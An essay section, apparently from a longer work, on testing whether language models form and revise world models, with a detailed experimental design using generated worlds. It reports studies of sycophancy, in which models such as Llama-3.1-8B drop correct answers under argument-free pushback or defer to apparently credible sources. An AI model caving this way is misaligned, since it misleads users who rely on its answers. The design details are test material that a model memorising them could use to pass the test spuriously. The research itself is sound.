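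Some models abandon correct answers under pushback that contains no argument. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often three small models did this. The rates were 38.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and 0.8 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, although the last figure is based on only twelve changed answers.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy is a useful behaviour misapplied. A model should revise its answers when it receives new information, but a sycophantic model gives a user's bare opinion too much weight. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the false claims more often when they came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often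 still as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

A tendency to please the user seems to explain little of this, because the user's claim had a similar effect whether the model expected the user or only an independent grader to see its answer.

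In a further comparison, half the suggestions correctly answered questions that the model had at first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions when they came from users and 27 per cent when the same suggestions came from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Opus barely distinguished between the two sources and changed its answers less often with both, so its lower rate with users does not show that it is less sycophantic. Prompts that told models to resist users also made them less responsive to credible sources.

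The length of the reply also affects how a model responds to pushback. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, caving in and correcting itself behave like two results of a single tendency to change the answer. With enough room to reason, they become distinct, and correction becomes the larger effect. The paper recommends reporting both rates. Comparing them isn't enough to show whether pushback helps, because that also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If it starts out right 80 per cent of the time, it must correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which it abandons right ones to keep the same accuracy.

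### Observations in one arm, assertions in the other

To distinguish a system that follows evidence from one that gives in when contradicted, an experiment can supply contrary observations in some trials and only contrary assertions in others. Wason's game suits this purpose. A program runs the game until the system has settled on "rises by two" and predicted the answers for a set of new triples. Every answer the program has given so far also fits "any increasing numbers", so it can leave the hidden rule undecided until this point and then assign the trial to a condition at random.

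In the evidence arm, the system tests 1-2-3, 5-9-40 and 2-30-31, and the program answers "yes" each time. In the assertion arm, somebody tells the system firmly, more than once, that its rule is wrong and that any increasing numbers will do, but the system sees no new triples. The system then predicts the answers for the original set again, without feedback. The set should include triples on which the two rules disagree, such as 4-5-11, and triples that both rules reject, such as 9-7-5, to catch a system that has started saying "yes" to everything.

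The system must be told that the person in the assertion arm has seen only the same record as the system. Otherwise, changing its answer could be reasonable, because the person might know the rule. The two arms together then distinguish four kinds of behaviour.

| | After contrary observations | After contrary assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | Predictions change | Predictions stay |
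| Gives way to any challenge | Predictions change | Predictions change |
| Keeps its first answer | Predictions stay | Predictions stay |
| Trusts people over observations | Predictions stay | Predictions change |

A system that changes its predictions in 85 per cent of evidence trials may belong in either of the first two rows, depending on how often it changes them in assertion trials. If it does so in 80 per cent of assertion trials, the observations made almost no difference. If it does so in only 10 per cent, the observations account for nearly all of the changes in the evidence trials.

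For a language model, both arms consist of text, and the model may have trouble telling an observation from a report of one. Shapira and colleagues found that most models gave nearly as much weight to a user's report of a lookup tool's answer as to the answer from the tool itself. The system should therefore submit the triples and receive the answers directly from the program. Both arms should also allow full-length replies, since a length limit alone may change a model's answer.

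The experimenter can make the test finer by varying how often the program's answers are wrong. Suppose the system is told that the hidden rule is "rises by two" with probability 0.8 and "any increasing numbers" with probability 0.2, and the program then answers "yes" to 1-2-3. If the answers are never wrong, the system should be certain of the second rule. If they are wrong 10 per cent of the time, it should give that rule a probability of 0.69. At 20 per cent the two rules are equally probable, and at 30 per cent the first rule is still more probable, at 0.63. A system that switches after every contrary answer will therefore be wrong at 30 per cent, and one that never switches will be wrong at zero and 10 per cent. Because a system that is told the probabilities can solve part of this by arithmetic, the experimenter should also run a version in which it has to learn from experience how often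 the answers are wrong.

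## What would a convincing experiment have to include?

A sceptic can explain each of the earlier results with a different heuristic, because no study applied all the main tests to the same unfamiliar worlds. A single experiment that did so would make such explanations much harder to defend.

The experiment should start from a definition of the ability it tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Nearly half of the definitions they found were contested. They advise researchers to state a definition, divide it into parts and measure each part separately. Someone who defines reasoning as building, using and rejecting models needs separate measures because an average score could hide that a system does the first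 two well and the third badly.

### The procedure

The laboratory first freezes the system's parameters and its harness. Eight outside teams then each write a generator, a program that produces small worlds by combining rules. Each generator produces five worlds from random numbers drawn in a public lottery, so nobody can pick worlds that suit the system. The system has no internet access.

A typical world has six unlabelled buttons and 2,000 states, each with its own picture on the screen. The system first tries a trivial practice world to learn how to reply. It then goes through four stages in each of the 40 worlds.

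1. It explores, with 500 button presses and no goal or reward. It can reset the world whenever it likes.
2. It answers questions without pressing anything. Ten questions ask where a series of six presses leads. In separate conversations, the laboratory also asks about the first four presses alone, and then about the last two, starting from whatever state the system named. Twenty more questions each alter one rule, and in ten of them the alteration makes no difference to the answer.
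3. It receives ten goals, one at a time. Each is a state to reach in at most twice as many presses as the shortest route needs.
4. It tries two fresh copies of the world, in random order. In one copy, a rule changes midway and nobody mentions it. In the other, no rule changes, but someone tells the system that one has. The system can report a change at any time, and it answers a set of prediction questions at the end of each copy.

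The split questions in the second stage measure consistency without requiring accuracy. A system that represents the four-room corridor as a loop will answer that two lefts from A lead to C. If the laboratory splits the question, the system will answer that one left from A leads to D, and that one left from D leads to C. These answers are false but consistent with each other. A heuristic that uses only the last few presses will often give different answers to the whole and split questions, because splitting changes which presses it can use. A system that always named the same state would pass this check but fail the others.

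In the fourth stage, after the rule changes, the system's goals must require a move that the change affects, or it may never discover the change. Warrier and colleagues found that random play never triggered the change within 1,000 steps in two of AutumnBench's 43 change-detection tasks. The system should know from the start that a rule might change, since otherwise it could reasonably blame a failed prediction on its own mistake. It should also know that the person who tells it about a change has seen only the record that the system has seen. A careful system would try to check what this person says, so it must answer the prediction questions before it can press anything else.

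In a world without chance, the system passes the detection test if it reports a change within ten presses of the first observation that is impossible under the old rules, and reports nothing in the unchanged copy before the false message. In a world with chance, the laboratory starts counting the ten presses when the probability of a change passes 95 per cent. Suppose a move that used to work 70 per cent of the time now never works, and the probability of such a change was 1 per cent beforehand. Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 1/0.3, so the probability passes 95 per cent at the seventh failure in a row. A system that reported a change after every failure would raise false alarms in the unchanged copy.

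### Why each part is there

Worlds written after a system's training ended guard against recall only if their rules are new. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, distinguish games with unknown or changing rules from new levels of a familiar game, which a player can handle with an existing model. They also want games that ordinary people find intuitive. This conflicts somewhat with the need for novelty, because the expectations that make a game intuitive to people also appear throughout a language model's training text. A reasonable compromise is to rely only on basic ideas about objects and space, as the ARC-AGI-3 games do, and to drop the usual links between keys and directions.

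Free exploration without known goals, as in WorldTest, leaves the modelling to the system and stops it from rehearsing routes.

The limit of 500 presses helps rule out a less obvious explanation, that the system has only memorised what it saw. Six buttons in 2,000 states make 12,000 transitions, so the system can observe at most about 4 per cent of them. A system that had inferred a few rules, each covering hundreds of states, could still answer questions about the rest, which a program that only stored its observations could not do.

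A cap on computation, perhaps two million tokens per world, prevents the laboratory from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best one. It also excludes a program that checks every rule a generator could write. Such a program would, in a sense, build and reject models, but its success would be little evidence about larger worlds, where it could never finish. The laboratory has to choose the harness before it sets the cap, because token use can depend on the harness. On the tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved with both of ARC Prize's harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with one than with the other, according to TNW. The cap should be generous, since a tight one could make a capable system fail.

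After the rules change, even a system that guessed them all correctly at first has a false model to give up. The false message then separates systems that follow evidence from those that back down whenever they are challenged.

The laboratory should publish its pass marks and predictions before it runs the test. In the 2020 debate over GPT-3, one participant complained that a vague test always lets people argue afterwards that the judges should have asked something else. Fixed pass marks also make it harder for enthusiasts to excuse a wrong answer because the working looked sensible.

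### Predicted results

The table gives the result that each of four rival explanations predicts.

| Measure | Recall | Collection of heuristics | Inaccurate model | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rules | Fails, often with an answer that fits a familiar world | Passes only where the usual cue still works | Makes errors that fit one mistaken set of rules | Passes |
| Consistency | Fails | Fails, most often on long series of presses | Passes | Passes |
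| New goals | Does about as well as random play | Reaches nearby goals | Fails where the route crosses the mistaken part | Passes |
| Detection of change | Misses most changes | Notices a button that stops working but misses subtler changes | Raises false alarms where its rules were already wrong | Passes |
| Revision on evidence but not on assertion | Keeps its answers in both copies | Corrects only the answer that failed | Changes related answers too, and ignores the false message | Passes |

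The last two columns assume that the system can revise its model. A system that could build and use an accurate model but not revise or reject it would do well on the first three measures and fail the last.

An inaccurate model is the hardest of the four to identify, because researchers have to work out its mistaken rules. With enough ingenuity, they can find rules that fit almost any short list of errors, so they should work out the rules from half of the system's answers and check them against the other half.

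A system may model some worlds and use heuristics in others. The laboratory should publish results for each world as well as the totals, so that readers can see whether failures cluster in particular worlds or on particular measures.

### Controls whose workings are known

Before testing the system, the laboratory should run the experiment on programs it has built. If the programs' results don't match the table, the experiment needs to be fixed.

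The experiment should include two programs that ought to fail the test. The first is a retrieval program with a large library of other worlds from the same eight generators, complete solutions to those worlds, and a record of everything it observed while exploring. It answers each question by copying the answer from the closest stored case. If it passes, the worlds are too alike, and a language model could pass in the same way. The second program predicts that each button will do whatever it has most often done before, so its score shows how well a simple heuristic can do.

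A planner that has the true rules and a list of the ways they might change should pass nearly everything. If it doesn't, some questions measure something other than knowledge of the world. AutumnBench had this problem, because a program with the exact rules scored below the human figure. The laboratory can also replace one of the planner's rules with a false one and run it again. The results should then match the column for an inaccurate model.

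Human participants are the third kind of control. If most people can't learn a world from 500 presses, a machine's failure there is weak evidence that it can't model worlds. Their scores also show how much harder each altered question is than its control. If 20 people try each world and each person tries two, the laboratory needs 400 people. They should be able to take notes, as the system can, and earn more for correct answers so that they make an effort. The laboratory should report the average and spread of their scores. A system doesn't have to match people to pass, since it can have a model of the world that is worse than a person's.

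### How many worlds are enough

The pass mark for each measure in a world is 80 per cent of the items, and the system passes a world only if it passes all five measures. If the measures were independent, a system that passed each one 79 per cent of the time would pass only about 31 per cent of worlds (0.79⁵). To pass 80 per cent of worlds, it would have to pass each measure about 96 per cent of the time.

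Suppose pilot tests on other worlds suggest that a system with a good model would pass 80 per cent of worlds, and that the best rival program would pass 30 per cent. (Both figures are invented.) If a system passes each of n worlds with probability p, it will pass np of them on average, with a standard deviation of

√(np(1 − p)).

Across 40 worlds, the modeller should pass about 32, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, and the rival about 12, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. A pass mark of 23 worlds is more than three standard deviations from both averages. The rival would reach it by luck about three times in 10,000, and the modeller would miss it about as often. With only ten worlds and a pass mark of six, the rival would reach the mark about 5 per cent of the time and the modeller would miss it about 3 per cent of the time.

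The number of worlds matters much more than the number of questions. A system that misunderstands one rule may get every question about it wrong, so 40 questions about one world provide far fewer than 40 independent observations.

The number of worlds needed also depends on how good the best rival is. If it passes 60 per cent of worlds, 40 worlds are no longer enough. Even with a pass mark of 29, the rival would succeed about 7 per cent of the time and the modeller would fail about 9 per cent of the time. Bringing both error rates below 1 per cent would take about 115 worlds. Such calculations are rare. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the tests they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

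### Why one generator is not enough

These figures treat the 40 worlds as independent samples, but worlds made by the same generator have features in common. A sceptic in the 2020 debate proposed requiring a system to play the computer game Snake perfectly on any map, with separate random maps for training and testing. A system could pass this test on thousands of new maps even if it had learned only how to play Snake.

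Suppose a system's skill works on every world from 40 per cent of the generators that people might write, and on no world from the rest. If the laboratory takes all 40 test worlds from one generator, the system has a 40 per cent chance of passing them all, and adding more worlds from that generator wouldn't reveal the limitation. If the 40 worlds come from eight generators, the chance falls to 0.4⁸, or less than one in a thousand.

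Using each generator for five worlds makes the total somewhat less precise. If results from the same generator have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the total doubles, because each world shares its generator with four others (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2). The two standard deviations rise to about 3.6 and 4.1, and the chance of each error at a pass mark of 23 rises to roughly half a per cent, which is still small enough.

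The eight generators should differ in more than their rules. Ying and colleagues recommend games that require different types of world model, including models of physical objects, of space and of other players' goals. Even with this variety, the experiment would test only small worlds, and Ying and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how well success in games carries over to the real world.

Warrier and colleagues report that six language models ranked similarly on AutumnBench and on a test of fixing real software, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between AutumnBench and the AIME mathematics competition was only 0.26. This is weak evidence that AutumnBench measures something that also matters in software work, because six models are very few, and newer or larger models may simply do better at both.

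### The network or the whole system

GPT-6 Astra has written programs to simulate a game and check its predictions. If a system passes the experiment this way, it is unclear how much of the result to credit to the neural network. The network may have worked out the rules, but an ordinary computer carried out the predictions.

The experiment should test the whole system, including any program that the system wrote and consults. If that program models the world, the system does too. A physicist who simulates a collision on a computer has still built the model, even if she could never do the arithmetic herself. But a successful test of the whole system does not show that the network could make the same predictions without the program.

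The laboratory can find out how much the program contributes by testing each world type with and without code execution, letting the system keep its reasoning and notes in both conditions. Each condition needs its own 40 worlds, because exploring a world twice would spoil the comparison. If the system passes in both conditions, its network can apply a model step by step in writing. If it passes only with code, it can build a model but needs to run code to use it reliably.

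The laboratory fixes the harness before anyone writes the generators, so the harness is unlikely to contain knowledge of the worlds. As a further check, the laboratory can put a much weaker network in the same harness. If the weaker network also passes, the first network's success is probably due mostly to the harness.

The laboratory can also secretly change one line of the simulator program that the system has written, so that the program predicts the wrong result for one button. If the system's answers follow the changed line, it relies on the program. If it then sees the real result, it should notice the conflict and correct the program. This test is impossible when the model exists only inside the network. It resembles editing the board inside the Othello network, but needs no access to the network's internal activity, because the program is text that the network produced and will later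 read.

The conclusion should state which system was tested. "GPT-6 Astra with code" and "GPT-6 Astra with notes" count as different systems, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

### When the test becomes training material

Once the laboratory publishes the experiment, developers can train on it by generating thousands of similar worlds. Even if they don't, discussions of the answers will enter the training text. A later system could then pass because it had practised, and the experiment would no longer test whether it models the world.

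This can happen without anyone copying the test. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they select methods that suit it, which in effect contaminates it. Keeping the test items secret doesn't fully solve the problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that a system can overfit even a private set of puzzles if they are too similar to the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, a balance that *ARC-AGI-3* reverses.

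Evidence on how quickly benchmarks wear out is less clear. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 no longer distinguished well between the best models. The proportion was 42.9 per cent for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 per cent for those more than five years old, a modest difference and not statistically significant by itself. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but there were only four. If secrecy halved the rate from a half to a quarter, we would expect one worn-out private benchmark instead of two, which is too small a difference to detect. The study also can't separate the effect of practising on a benchmark from real progress, because the best models will have similar scores on any test they have all genuinely mastered.

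The objection doesn't affect the laboratory's existing results. If the laboratory fixed the system's parameters before anyone wrote the worlds, publishing the worlds later can't change how the system passed, so only later systems need a new test.

For those systems, the laboratory can reuse the design but not the generators. Ying and colleagues accept that games don't stay novel, so they propose a benchmark that keeps producing new ones. They suggest that language models help write the games and people check that they are learnable. This would reduce the work, but a language model might write rules that it and related models can easily guess, so at least some of the teams should work without one.

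The old generators remain useful for measuring the effect of practice. Suppose a later system passes 36 of 40 new worlds from the old generators but only 14 of 40 from new ones, while people find both sets equally hard. Most of its success on the first set must then come from familiarity with the old generators. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's creators decide in advance when to revise or retire it, and a large gap like this would be a good reason to retire a generator.

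If the system passes about as many worlds from the new generators as from the old, its practice has taught it something general. Its models would be no less real if a developer had trained it on thousands of artificial worlds for this purpose. A critic could still suggest that the system has no model and has only learned very general patterns. Ying and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a system could adapt quickly in that way. But to explain a pass in this experiment, those patterns would have to produce correct predictions under altered rules, routes to new goals and coordinated revisions after a change, all in worlds whose rules nobody had written when the training ended.
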